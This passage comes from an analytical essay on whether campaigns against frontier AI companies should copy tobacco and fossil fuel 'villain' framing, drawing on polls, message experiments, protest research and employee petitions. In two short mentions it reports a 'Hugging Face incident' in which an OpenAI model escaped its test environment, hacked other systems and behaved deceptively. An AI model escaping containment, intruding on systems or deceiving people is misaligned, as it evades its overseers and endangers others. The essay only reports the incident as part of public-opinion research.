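Fossil fuels are a closer comparison, because much of the harm still lay in the future when campaigners began to blame the companies. In 2012, the writer Bill McKibben argued in *Rolling Stone* that "movements require enemies" and that climate change had lacked one. He proposed the fossil fuel industry, calling it "Public Enemy Number One to the survival of our planetary civilization". As evidence, he wrote that the world could emit about 565 more gigatons of carbon dioxide and still have a reasonable chance of staying below two degrees of warming, but that burning the reserves companies and countries already planned to use would release 2,795 gigatons.

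This argument accused companies of something they were going to do, and the "Exxon Knew" campaign added an accusation about what they had already done. In 2015, journalists at InsideClimate News and the *Los Angeles Times* reported that Exxon's own scientists had warned its managers about global warming from the late 1970s. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's Climate Change Communications* (2017), Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes compared the company's private and public writing. They found that 80 per cent of its internal documents acknowledged that people were warming the planet, but only 12 per cent of its paid newspaper editorials did, and 81 per cent of the editorials expressed doubt. Supran and colleagues later checked the warming projections that Exxon's scientists had made between 1977 and 2003, and judged that between 63 and 83 per cent had proved accurate.

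"Exxon Knew" became a strong accusation partly because campaigners made it late. By 2015, the planet had warmed enough for anyone to check the company's forecasts against recorded temperatures. Campaigners against AI companies can't wait for similar confirmation when the forecast is human extinction.

Even with such evidence, the campaign has had little success in court. New York's attorney general sued Exxon for misleading investors about the costs of climate regulation, and lost in 2019. The judge stressed that the case was about securities fraud and that his ruling did not absolve the company of contributing to climate change. Dozens of American states, cities and counties have also sued oil companies, but none seems to have won damages at trial.

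Divestment, in which campaigners ask universities, churches and pension funds to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies, spread much further. By 2023, more than 1,600 institutions with around $40 trillion in assets had made some commitment to divest, according to the campaign's own database. The $40 trillion includes everything those institutions owned, so the shares they sold were worth far less, and other investors bought them. Exxon made a record profit of nearly $56 billion in 2022, and global emissions from fossil fuels have continued to rise.

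In *Stranded Assets and the Fossil Fuel Divestment Campaign* (2013), Atif Ansar, Ben Caldecott and James Tilbury of Oxford University had argued that the sales themselves would do little but that the stigma could do more. They found that almost all the divestment campaigns they reviewed, including those against tobacco and apartheid South Africa, had helped to bring about restrictive laws. This success rate is probably too high, because famous campaigns are easier to review than forgotten ones. Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman (2019) later studied American news coverage and found that milder ideas such as a carbon tax received more attention once McKibben's campaign had entered the debate, though the United States still has no national carbon tax.

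### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The table compares the three industries. For AI companies, it considers only catastrophic risk.

| | Tobacco | Fossil fuels | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths so far | More than 7 million a year | Many from extreme heat, though hard to count | None |
| What companies said about the danger | Denied it while knowing of it | Studied it, then publicly cast doubt on it | Executives warn of it |
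| Benefit to the customer | Small | Heating, transport and electricity | Large for many users |
| What one customer gains by quitting | Several years of life | Almost no protection | Almost no protection |
| Worried employees | A few whistleblowers | Some company scientists | More than 1,200 signed one petition |
| What one country can achieve alone | Protect its own people | Cut its share of emissions | Stop companies at home, but not abroad |

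The most important difference may be that a teenager angered by the "truth" campaign could protect himself immediately by not smoking, whereas someone who cancels a ChatGPT subscription is in as much danger from an AI catastrophe as before. She also loses a product that may help her at work, while a smoker who quits gives up one that is likely to kill him.

An attack on the companies could also turn into contempt for their customers. *Is the perceived public stigma of smokers associated with value opposites?*, a Norwegian study, notes growing evidence that tobacco denormalization has helped to stigmatise people who still smoke. AI campaigners need many chatbot users to vote for restrictions on the companies, so they have even more reason than Mahood had to criticise the companies without criticising their customers.

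Tobacco campaigners could also succeed a little at a time. Each person who never starts smoking may be a life saved, so it was worth keeping 300,000 teenagers from smoking even though millions of other people carried on. But an AI catastrophe might need only one developer. If disgrace drove three of five frontier companies out of business, the remaining two could still build the dangerous system, perhaps with staff hired from the other three. Fossil fuel campaigns are more like tobacco campaigns, because every ton of carbon dioxide kept out of the atmosphere reduces warming.

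A country can protect its people by taxing cigarettes and banning smoking in restaurants, whatever its neighbours do. But if California closed every AI company in the state, Californians would still be exposed to whatever a company in Texas or China built. Governments may also want frontier AI for their armed forces. They had no comparable use for cigarettes, though they did benefit from the tax revenue.

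The tobacco campaign was slow, too. In 1964, the US Surgeon General declared that smoking caused lung cancer. California did not begin its campaign against the industry until 1990, and the companies still sell trillions of cigarettes a year. If Wynd Kaufmyn is right that extinction could come within one to three years, there isn't time to repeat the tobacco campaign.

The comparison works much better for lobbying and funded research. Jacobin's *Big Tech Is Taking Cues From Big Tobacco's Playbook* (2023) accused technology companies of lobbying tirelessly and paying for academic work to cite in their defence. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla (2021) found that more than half of the computer science professors at four leading universities whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology companies. This doesn't show that the professors' work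 was wrong, but AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* points out that studies of several industries have found strong correlations between company funding and research results, and there is no obvious reason for AI to be an exception.

AI companies have also started to buy friendly media outlets, which Mahood would have recognised as normalization. In April 2026, OpenAI announced that it had bought TBPN, a technology video podcast known for chummy interviews with executives such as Altman, in a deal valued in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

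### Executives who warn instead of denying

Unlike the tobacco executives who testified to Congress, AI executives have warned of the danger in public. It is therefore easy to show that they knew about it, but hard to show that they hid it. The anti-smoking campaign "Truth" depended on the accusation of hiding, since it told teenagers that tobacco companies were lying to them.

An AI company could still have something like Yeaman's memo in its files. An executive might have told colleagues that the chance of catastrophe was far higher than he admitted in public, or a company might have buried a test showing that its model could help someone build a biological weapon. Nothing so damning seems to have emerged. AI Frontiers complains that a once fairly open research community has become much more secretive since 2020. That would make such a document harder to find, but secrecy can also protect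 trade secrets and doesn't prove guilt. Alex Bores complains that companies call for regulation while paying lobbyists to oppose it. This is closer to the tobacco pattern, but the deception is about politics rather than whether the product is dangerous.

Some critics think the AI industry's warnings of catastrophe are themselves deceptive. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that they distract policymakers from harms that AI already causes. It notes that a 2016 American government document and a 2021 European Commission document did not list societal collapse among AI's risks. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the extinction warning that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed that May, then praised the voluntary rules that big AI companies had designed. Months later, she pushed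 to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

This is good evidence that companies can be comfortable with the warning, but poor evidence that they invented it. Many academics with nothing to sell signed the same statement, and researchers were writing about the danger long before OpenAI existed. Even so, the disagreement among the AI companies' critics is a problem for anyone who wants to copy the tobacco campaign. Anti-smoking groups agreed on what the lie was, whereas some of these critics accuse the companies of endangering the world and others accuse them of making the danger up.

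In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport offers a way to accuse AI companies without settling whether they believe their own warnings. If they do, he argues, they must stop at once and try to stop everyone else. If they don't, they are frightening millions of people for the benefit of a few shareholders, which he considers just as monstrous. This argument leaves out the executive who sincerely believes that a more careless rival would replace him. Such an executive may be wrong, but he is neither lying nor indifferent to the danger, and it would be hard to make a "truth" advertisement about him.

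### Refusing their money and their company

In *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller predicted that public anger over lost jobs, sexual uses of AI and violence could cut off the industry's supply of talent and money. He imagined parents disowning AI researchers and landlords refusing to rent to them. He took no position in the essay on whether such a backlash would be good, but he told a commenter that he would probably go on to argue for one as a way to reduce the risk of extinction.

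One reader objected that video games and the internet were stigmatized too, but nobody banned them, and that AI's huge benefits gave companies a strong reason to continue. Miller replied that other fields, such as behaviour genetics, had also promised great benefits before moral condemnation crippled them. But those fields never had hundreds of millions of paying or regular customers. Miller's scenario is also much harsher than tobacco industry denormalization. Mahood wanted to expose how companies behaved, not to get their chemists evicted. Stigma as harsh as Miller's would fall heavily on allies inside the companies.

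Milder versions are easier to defend. *Stop calling them labs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks people to call OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind "companies", because "labs" makes them sound like harmless seekers of knowledge. "Companies" is more accurate, and using it has no downside. A university could also decline to name a building after an AI company, or a conference could refuse its sponsorship.

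Refusing research money from AI companies is harder than refusing it from tobacco companies. A medical journal lost little by turning away tobacco-funded papers, since governments and charities also pay for research on smoking. Many AI safety researchers depend on AI companies for grants, computing power or early access to models. Scientists could buy cigarettes in a shop and test them, but outsiders need a company's permission to test an unreleased model. If independent testers refused all contact with AI companies, the public would know less about the models, and the companies might welcome that. Testers can instead accept access but refuse payment, and insist on the right to publish what they find.

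Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, which let pension funds choose whether to hold them. Google, Meta and Microsoft are harder to avoid, because they make up a large part of most index funds and earn most of their money from businesses other than AI. A fund that sold its Google shares over AI would also give up its stake in Google's search business. The fossil fuel divestment campaign suggests that such sales would not deprive the companies of money, and would mainly start an argument about whether a respectable institution should own the shares.

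Campaigners could also ask governments to adopt something like the tobacco treaty's Article 5.3. Sixteen AI companies signed the Seoul commitments at a summit hosted by governments, which would not invite cigarette makers to play a similar role at a health summit. But health ministries can understand lung cancer without a tobacco company's help, whereas officials often need AI companies to explain what their newest models can do, so a complete ban on contact would leave them ignorant. Governments could still publish a record of each meeting, keep company lobbyists away from the drafting of the rules, and require companies to hand over evidence and answer questions.

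## Does naming a villain win public support?

Campaigners against AI companies want public support, which can mean three different things. People may agree with a policy when a pollster describes it, care enough about AI for it to affect their vote, or take part by writing to a politician, giving money or joining a march. An accusation could change one of these without changing the others. These different meanings make support harder to measure than the effect of anti-tobacco advertisements, which campaigners could judge by counting the teenagers who smoked. Most of the evidence is about whether people agree with the campaigners' policies, and many already do.

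### Distrust before the accusation

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026. Sixty-five per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8 per cent said it had done too much. Even among Republicans, 53 per cent said too little. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 1,007 likely voters surveyed in June preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78 per cent to 8, and standards led by government to standards led by companies by 62 per cent to 24.

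British opinion is similar. *UK Compass* (2026), by the research group Diffusion, surveyed 2,911 adults in late 2025 (2,774 after weighting). It found that 85 per cent wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and 10 per cent preferred voluntary guidelines.

Many people also distrust the companies already. In Diffusion's survey, unfavourable views of AI companies outnumbered favourable ones by 24 percentage points, and by 33 points when the question called them American. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, in which 42 per cent thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind and 33 per cent thought they did. An accuser could still win over some of that 33 per cent, but would be telling many others what they already believe.

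Lowering trust in the companies might increase support for restrictions. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found, in a 2023 American survey, that people who trusted AI companies less were more inclined to support slowing or banning advanced AI. But this is a correlation, and someone who fears AI may distrust the companies because they build it. People who trusted the government more also supported regulation more, so campaigners who say that the companies have bought the government might weaken support for regulation.

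There isn't much room to increase agreement with regulation in general. Of every 1,000 voters in the June poll, 780 chose mandatory standards over no regulation and 140 were unsure. Winning over all the unsure voters would increase the number of supporters by 18 per cent. But if only 1 supporter in 100 writes to Congress, persuading one more in every 100 to write would double the number of letters.

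Support for a pause has more room to grow. When the AI Policy Institute offered voters a choice between mandatory standards and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, standards won by 66 per cent to 21. The same ban beat no regulation by 63 per cent to 17, and 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Many voters therefore seem willing to stop the companies, but would rather regulate them when that is an option. Naming a villain might change that preference by convincing people that the named companies would evade the standards, though nobody seems to have tested this.

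In the five-country survey, people also ranked AI as less of a concern than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A politician can safely ignore a policy that 80 per cent of voters support if hardly any of them will base their vote on it.

### Naming the opponents of climate action

Climate researchers have tested the effect of naming villains more directly than anyone working on AI. *Calling attention to opponents of climate action in climate and health messaging* (Kotcher, Luong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 2,201 American adults in February 2022 and randomly divided them into five groups. One group read no message, and the other four read versions of a warning from concerned health professionals about how climate change damages people's health. One version mentioned no opponent, while the other three also blamed fossil fuel chief executives and their lobbyists, politicians,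 or both for opposing climate action.

Compared with the warning alone, naming an opponent made people more engaged with climate change, more supportive of policies to limit it, and more likely to say they would campaign for those policies. The version that blamed both executives and politicians tended to have the largest effects. The effects appeared across the political spectrum, especially among conservatives. Every version of the warning also made people trust health professionals more than reading nothing did, so making an accusation didn't seem to damage their credibility.

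Daily Kos' *Doctor's Orders* (2023), a post on a left-wing American site, welcomed the study as proof that doctors need not fear a backlash, but added that this was true "coming from healthcare professionals, anyway". The qualification matters because few people suspect a doctor of wanting to abolish the oil industry for its own sake. A protester chained to OpenAI's door starts with less goodwill than a doctor. A former employee of an AI company might come closer, though some listeners would wonder whether he had a grudge.

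Climate change was also causing visible harm when participants read these messages. Anyone who had been through a heatwave or breathed wildfire smoke could connect the warning with their own experience. People who read an accusation about human extinction have no such experience to connect it with.

The executives in Kotcher and colleagues' study were also accused of a different offence, opposing a remedy rather than causing the harm. The nearest equivalent in AI is Alex Bores's complaint about the companies' lobbying. Guido Reichstadter's charge of endangerment is much less similar. If the climate result applies to AI at all, it should apply best to Bores's complaint, because the lobbying has already happened and people can be angry about it without accepting any forecast.

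The experiment isolated the effect of blame fairly well, because the versions shared the same warning. But mentioning an opponent also explained why so little had been done about the problem, and some readers may have responded more to that explanation than to the villain. The researchers measured what people said they intended to do and did not check whether they did it.

ScienceUpFirst's *registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most cited climate messages* summarises experiments on 13,000 Americans in which messages changed beliefs about climate change but did not increase donations to environmental causes. Even the most influential message moved beliefs by only a few percentage points, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides*.

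The appeal of a corporate villain may also vary by country. BriefGlance's *The Climate Code* describes a study in which a message about "Anti-Corporate Greed" raised support for cutting fossil fuel pollution by 20 points among right-leaning Italians, the largest gain any message produced among right-leaning people in the study. But Italy was the only country where economic and anti-corporate messages did best, and people in Britain responded more to health risks and protecting nature. The 20-point gain is also likely to be partly luck, because it was the largest among many groups and messages.

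### Messages about AI

Three projects have tested messages about AI, but none of them compared a message with a culprit to the same message without one.

| Test | Who ran it | What participants did | Did it isolate blame? | Did it measure action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues, October 2025 | Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations | 1,063 Americans chose the most and least motivating of 18 messages | No, it compared subjects such as jobs and extinction | No, it asked what would make people act |
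| *UK Compass*, late 2025 | Diffusion and CPS Insights, with YouGov collecting the data | British adults rated five recorded messages from 0 to 100 | No, the messages also differed in subject and remedy | No, it recorded only past political activity |
| Engagious, July and August 2026 | Engagious, an American research firm | Liberals and conservatives in focus groups rated scripts as they listened | No, it used executives as witnesses | No |

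Trippenbach and colleagues divided their 18 messages among six themes: children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Jobs came first, and children also did very well. Extinction came last overall and last or second-last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

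This method makes people pick a least motivating message even if they would sign a petition about all four, so the extinction message's last place doesn't show that talk of extinction puts people off. The ranking does suggest that a campaign with one minute of someone's attention should probably talk about jobs or children if its only goal is a signature.

The researchers suggest that people avoid messages that remind them of death, an idea from terror management theory in psychology. They acknowledge having no direct evidence of this for AI, and a large study across many laboratories failed to replicate one of the theory's classic experiments. A simpler explanation is that people know somebody who might lose a job.

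Their data show that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero when hundreds of experts and executives signed the 2023 statement about extinction. Searches rose in August 2025, after news reports about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide and whose parents sued OpenAI. But the public learned of a victim and an accused company on the same day, so we can't tell which of them made people look up regulation.

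Diffusion's participants moved a slider while they listened to each message. The highest-rated message, which averaged 75.4 out of 100, accused technology firms led by American billionaires of taking British artists' work without payment. When the recording reached the words "that's not progress; it's robbery", the average rating rose by 11.6 points in eight seconds. This is the closest anyone has come to observing an accusation against AI companies take effect, but it concerned something the companies had already done to people who could complain about it.

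Diffusion concluded that naming specific actors, a concrete harm and a clear remedy best predicted a message's success, but five messages are too few to establish that. The runner-up, which scored 72.7, called for an independent regulator with the power to switch off unsafe systems, and the actor it named was the regulator.

The message about workers is harder to interpret. When the recording said that global corporations wanted to replace British workers with AI and pocket the profits, ratings in two groups fell below the neutral mark of 50. *UK Compass* interprets this as the villain "working as intended", with listeners objecting to the corporations rather than the message. That may be right, since the ratings recovered when the recording reached the remedy. But if a rise at "robbery" and a fall at "corporations" are both taken as evidence that naming a villain works, no result could have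 been evidence against it.

Of the five messages in Diffusion, the one about keeping AI under human control got the weakest response while people listened, ending at 66.1. Diffusion describes only the message about innovation and growth as lacking a villain, so having one doesn't seem to have been enough to make a long-term danger gripping. In a focus group, one woman thought you could "just turn it off". But listeners warmed to the message after they had time to think, and the group most worried about AI then gave it 77. In a separate comparison, an argument about "takeover" did slightly better with the most populist voters than one about wealth. British people may be slow to respond to warnings of catastrophe but still care about them.

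In Diffusion's best-known result, 63.5 per cent of people preferred to "rein in the unchecked power of billionaires", while 27.1 per cent preferred to support business and engineers to drive growth. The first option won 90 per cent of Green voters and 55 per cent of voters for Reform, the right-wing populist party. These groups agree on little else, so their shared dislike of billionaires is useful to know about when building a coalition. Diffusion recommends presenting AI regulation as a way to curb tech billionaires, but the options it quotes don't mention AI. Everybody also answered the same question, so the result doesn't show that mentioning billionaires makes anyone keener to regulate AI.

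### Executives as witnesses

In July, Engagious told focus groups that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reported that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and made future catastrophes seem plausible to people who might otherwise have dismissed warnings about them as fearmongering.

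That is a promising result for campaigners, because an incident gives them a real event to point to even if nobody has died. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script between the rounds, such as dropping a claim that AI makes people dumber and admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction. The firm didn't report how many people took part and had no control group, so the incident may have had less effect than it was credited with.

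In the first round, participants supported six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so persuading them that the danger was real wasn't necessary to win their support. It may have made them care more, but Engagious didn't report whether any of them later took action.

### Villains need heroes

Political scientists who study policy stories have found that the hero may matter more than the villain. In *Cultural Characters and Climate Change* (2014), Michael Jones gave some Americans a plain list of facts about climate change and others a story with heroes and villains. He wrote three versions of the story to suit people with different values. The stories seemed to work mainly through readers' liking for the hero. Some readers may have liked the hero because they already agreed with him, so the hero's effect is hard to separate from their prior beliefs.

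AI campaigns have far more villains than heroes. No one in Diffusion's five focus groups could name a person they trusted on AI. One participant complained that there was "no Brian Cox for AI", referring to the physicist who presents popular science programmes on British television. Independent regulators were the most popular institution in the survey, with a net favourability of 26 points. The government's AI Security Institute scored 8 points lower, mostly because 54 per cent of people had no opinion of it.

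Diffusion's second most successful message featured a regulator, an unexciting hero. A regulator also gives angry listeners something to ask for. By contrast, a chant of "Quit your job!" outside OpenAI casts the employees as the only possible heroes and gives passers-by nothing to do.

### How an accusation can backfire

People who dislike a company may also dislike a law that seems to suit it, and campaigners have probably thought about this danger least. Menon, Nissen and Osgood tested this on 2,000 Americans in February 2023 (*Climate regulation's effects on businesses and public support for climate action*, 2025). Of these, 800 read that new climate rules would be especially costly for small and medium-sized companies and would have fewer negative effects on large ones. Another 800 read that the rules would be especially costly for heavy polluters, and the remaining 400 read nothing.

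People who had read that large companies would cope more easily supported climate regulation less than either of the other groups did. On a seven-point scale, the gap in support between readers of the two texts was 0.57 points among people with a relatively negative view of big business and 0.31 among those with a more positive view. The difference between those gaps was statistically significant only after the researchers controlled for factors such as party and education. Resentment of large corporations seems to have reduced support for the policy.

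The text about large firms also said that some small businesses might shut down, so sympathy for them could explain much of the result. The text didn't accuse the large firms of lobbying for the rules or of doing anything wrong. An explicit accusation might have a bigger effect, or might make people want stricter rules.

Opponents of AI regulation already say that leading AI companies want it because they can afford the lawyers and their smaller competitors can't. A campaigner who has spent a year telling people not to trust Altman makes this argument easier to believe. When Altman asks for government oversight, as he did at the United Nations, her audience may conclude that oversight is a trick.

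Campaigners can reduce this risk by supporting rules that apply only to the largest developers, and by saying so prominently. Villain framing is also safer when the companies are fighting a law than when they are asking for one. OpenAI's opposition to mandatory outside audits makes an accuser's story simple, because the villain opposes the remedy. When executives ask for help in slowing down, she has to explain why she agrees with the people she is accusing.

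An accusation can also damage trust in the government that has to provide the remedy. In Diffusion's survey, 80 per cent of people distrusted the British government's ability to control AI. If campaigners add that politicians are beholden to the companies, some listeners will demand better politicians and others will give up. Kotcher and colleagues' most successful message blamed politicians as well as executives, so blaming politicians need not make people give up. But people may have trusted a government to build wind farms more than they would trust it to control a technology it barely understands.

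Diffusion's focus groups offer a little evidence on who feels resigned about AI. The lead author traced how 48 participants connected their complaints about AI to things they valued. People who talked about the rich and powerful tended to think that institutions could still act. Resignation was more common among people who talked about machines outrunning us. Gamson's theory of injustice would predict this pattern, but it may also arise because hopeful people look for somebody to hold responsible. Most participants fell between the two types, and only 13 clearly believed that action was possible.

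The choice of villain can lead people to support the wrong policy. Diffusion asked randomly chosen groups how important it was for Britain to develop its own AI. Of those who got a neutral question, 53 per cent said it was very or extremely important. The figure rose to 63 per cent when the question added "rather than relying on technologies from the United States". Blaming American companies might therefore increase support for a British competitor, which would not help someone who thinks too many companies are already developing AI.

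A villain may also be associated with one political side. Among Reform voters, 44 per cent approved of Musk, compared with only 3 per cent of Greens, so naming him could split people who unite behind a general complaint about billionaires. In America, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found a smaller partisan gap on AI regulation than on any other policy area it tested. Campaigners risk widening that gap if they turn a dispute about AI companies into one about Trump.

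### Blocking the door is a separate question

Naming a villain and using confrontational tactics are separate choices. A doctor can accuse an oil executive in a calm letter, and a protester can block a motorway without accusing anyone. Campaigns against AI companies often do both, so people who dislike these campaigns may be reacting to tactics such as chaining doors rather than to the accusation.

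*The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, reports six experiments in which people learned about more or less extreme protests for causes that included animal rights and opposition to abortion. The paper defines extreme protests as those that harm others or are highly disruptive. People supported a movement less when its protests were more extreme, and in five of the six experiments they also became less supportive of its central cause. This happened largely regardless of their previous views. They identified less with protesters whose behaviour they thought immoral.

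By that definition, blockading OpenAI's office is more extreme than marching past it. A hunger strike is harder to classify because the protester harms only himself and everyone else can walk past. Elliot Callender's fast outside Anthropic may therefore lose the movement less support than Stop AI's blockades, though onlookers could still find it disturbing or manipulative.

Extreme groups can help their moderate allies even while harming their own reputation. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested this radical flank effect in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about the climate. They kept the description of a moderate group the same and changed what a second group in the same movement did or wanted. People supported the moderates more when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, because the moderates looked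 less radical by comparison. A radical agenda alone didn't have this effect.

If the same is true of AI, Stop AI's blockades could make PauseAI look reasonable, but Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence would not. The effect has some support outside the laboratory. Social Change Lab surveyed 1,415 British people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's ring road, in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, although other events that week could have played a part.

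Participants in the experiments also knew which group had done what. Television viewers may not know the difference between PauseAI, Stop AI and Stop the AI Race, and a report about "AI protesters" won't make it clear. The moderates can gain from the comparison only if people notice that they are a separate group. PauseAI therefore has a selfish reason, as well as a moral one, to condemn violence publicly and avoid association with other groups' blockades.

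### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment seems to have tested whether accusing an AI company or its chief executive wins support for preventing a catastrophe, or how the public reacts to different protests against AI companies. Researchers could test the accusation by giving four groups the same warning about extinction and changing only the culprit. One version would blame competition, another OpenAI, and a third Altman, while the fourth would name no culprit. Repeating the experiment with a warning about job losses would show whether naming a villain wins support only when people can already see a harm.

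The researchers should ask whether people prefer a pause to safety standards, since almost everyone already agrees with some regulation. They should also ask people to rank AI against other problems, both during the study and again a month later. To measure participation, they could offer everyone a button that sends a real message to their representative. Companies accused in a real campaign will respond, so half the participants should then read the companies' best reply, including the claim that strict rules would only help the biggest firms.

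Measuring participation would make the experiment expensive. If 5 per cent of people normally send the message and naming a villain raises that to 6 per cent, researchers would need about 8,100 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Testing all eight versions of the warning would take about 65,000 people, not counting any more needed to test replies. Kotcher and colleagues had about 440 people in each group, enough to detect changes in attitude but probably too few to detect an effect of this size on behaviour.

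A campaign group could run a smaller test almost for free. PauseAI could send half its mailing list an email blaming the AI race and the other half an email blaming a company, then count how many people in each half wrote to their representatives. The result would show which email gets more subscribers to act, but subscribers are already worried about AI, so it wouldn't show how to persuade people who aren't.

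## Does it drive away sympathetic people inside the companies?

The people who build frontier AI also hear these accusations, sometimes on their way into the office. Many of them already believe the danger is real, which makes them potential allies. Critics of villain framing fear that it makes enemies of these people, while its defenders think it gives them a reason to speak up. Nobody seems to have published a survey of AI company staff's views on the protests, so the best evidence is what employees have signed and said, along with research on other industries.

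### What insiders have that protesters lack

Campaigners against AI companies have more sympathizers inside the industry than such campaigners usually do. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition by employees in July, listed 1,171 signatories at one point, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned of "a real risk" that AI's capabilities would advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, added in terms a protester might use that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

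Employees also know things that campaigners don't. They see a model's test results before the public does, and they know whether the testers had enough time. Outsiders wouldn't have learned how little computing power OpenAI's Superalignment team received if people familiar with the team hadn't talked to journalists.

Staff also have leverage, because experienced AI researchers are scarce and rivals will gladly hire them. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, in which the company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Amodei seems to think OpenAI's staff have similar influence. In a leaked memo from early 2026, quoted by Platformer, he wrote that OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms mainly because its leaders "cared about placating employees". But he was writing about a rival, and he soon apologised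 for the memo and said it did not reflect his considered views.

Employees don't always use their leverage in favour of caution, as OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 when they helped to bring Sam Altman back.

### What employees have been willing to sign

In June 2024, eleven current or former OpenAI employees and two current or former Google DeepMind employees signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They listed risks up to a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction", according to VentureBeat. They also said AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. They asked the companies not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

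About half of the thirteen signed anonymously. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that they offered few details of the alleged recklessness. That is a fair complaint, but the signatories' point was that confidentiality agreements stopped them from giving details. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign an agreement never to disparage OpenAI when he left, although he expected his refusal to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later dropped such agreements and said people could keep their shares.)

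*Pacing the Frontier* attracted ninety times as many signatories two years later. Part of the reason is surely that the danger had become more obvious, since OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face hack the week before. Another difference is that the thirteen blamed the companies, while the 1,171 blamed "intense competitive pressure" and asked the American government for help.

The companies readily agreed with the second group. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) includes a statement from Anthropic that it was "glad to see broad agreement", and OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to the work. An Anthropic engineer took little risk by signing a statement that her chief executive had signed. The petition is therefore good evidence that many insiders are worried, but weak evidence that they would oppose their employers.

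Former employees are blunter. In 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge to hear their views in Elon Musk's lawsuit and accused the company of betraying the mission that had attracted them. Less than two weeks later, several of them signed another open letter against OpenAI's restructuring, Fortune reported. Former technology workers joined the San Francisco march of March 2026, according to Futurism, and Jacob Coxon protested at Anthropic about two months after resigning from it. The difference could mean that fear keeps current staff quiet, or just that the angriest people leave.

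### Why sympathetic staff might fall silent

People tend to defend a group they belong to when outsiders attack it. In *It's OK If We Say It, but You Can't* (2002), Matthew Hornsey, Tina Oppes and Alicia Svensson found that people took criticism of their group much better from a fellow member than from an outsider, even when the words were the same. Hornsey and Armin Imani later found that Australians were no kinder to a foreign critic who had lived in Australia than to one who hadn't. They seemed to care more about whether the critic had their interests at heart than about how much the critic knew. If AI companies are similar, a protester will not win over the staff just by being well informed, and a former employee may win them over only if they think she still wants them to succeed.

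A sympathetic employee may also worry about being associated with the protesters. One critic within the AI safety movement warned the hunger strikers of 2025 that they were "more likely to marginalize" their views than to make them mainstream. He was thinking mainly of the public, but the same could happen in an office. If a researcher raises human extinction in a meeting, her colleagues may now associate the subject with the man on hunger strike outside.

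Some research suggests that anger is a poor motive for insiders. Kellogg Insight's *Why Anger Gets in the Way of Employee Activism* (2020) describes three studies by Katherine DeCelles, Scott Sonenshein and Brayden King. In the first, they surveyed 103 people in finance who sympathised with Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protest against the banks. DeCelles found many of them in Manhattan bars after work, because at lunch they didn't want to admit their sympathy in front of colleagues. The angrier these insiders were, the less likely they were to plan any action. Among 160 protesters camped at the site, the angrier ones were slightly more likely to plan action, but the effect wasn't statistically significant.

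The researchers then ran an experiment with employed people who cared about a social issue. Some thought about an issue at their own workplace, and others about one at businesses in general. Half of each group described what made them angriest about the issue. Participants then rated how likely they were to act, out of 5.

| | Described the issue calmly | Described what made them angry |
|---|---|---|
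| Thinking about their own workplace | 4.15 | 3.88 |
| Thinking about businesses in general | 3.85 | 4.35 |

Anger made both groups more afraid for their reputations at work, but only those thinking about their own workplace became less willing to act because of this fear. King pointed out that employees can't turn up at the boss's office with a protest sign and then walk away. He suggested that campaigners might appeal to employees' loyalty and pride instead, though the researchers had not tested this.

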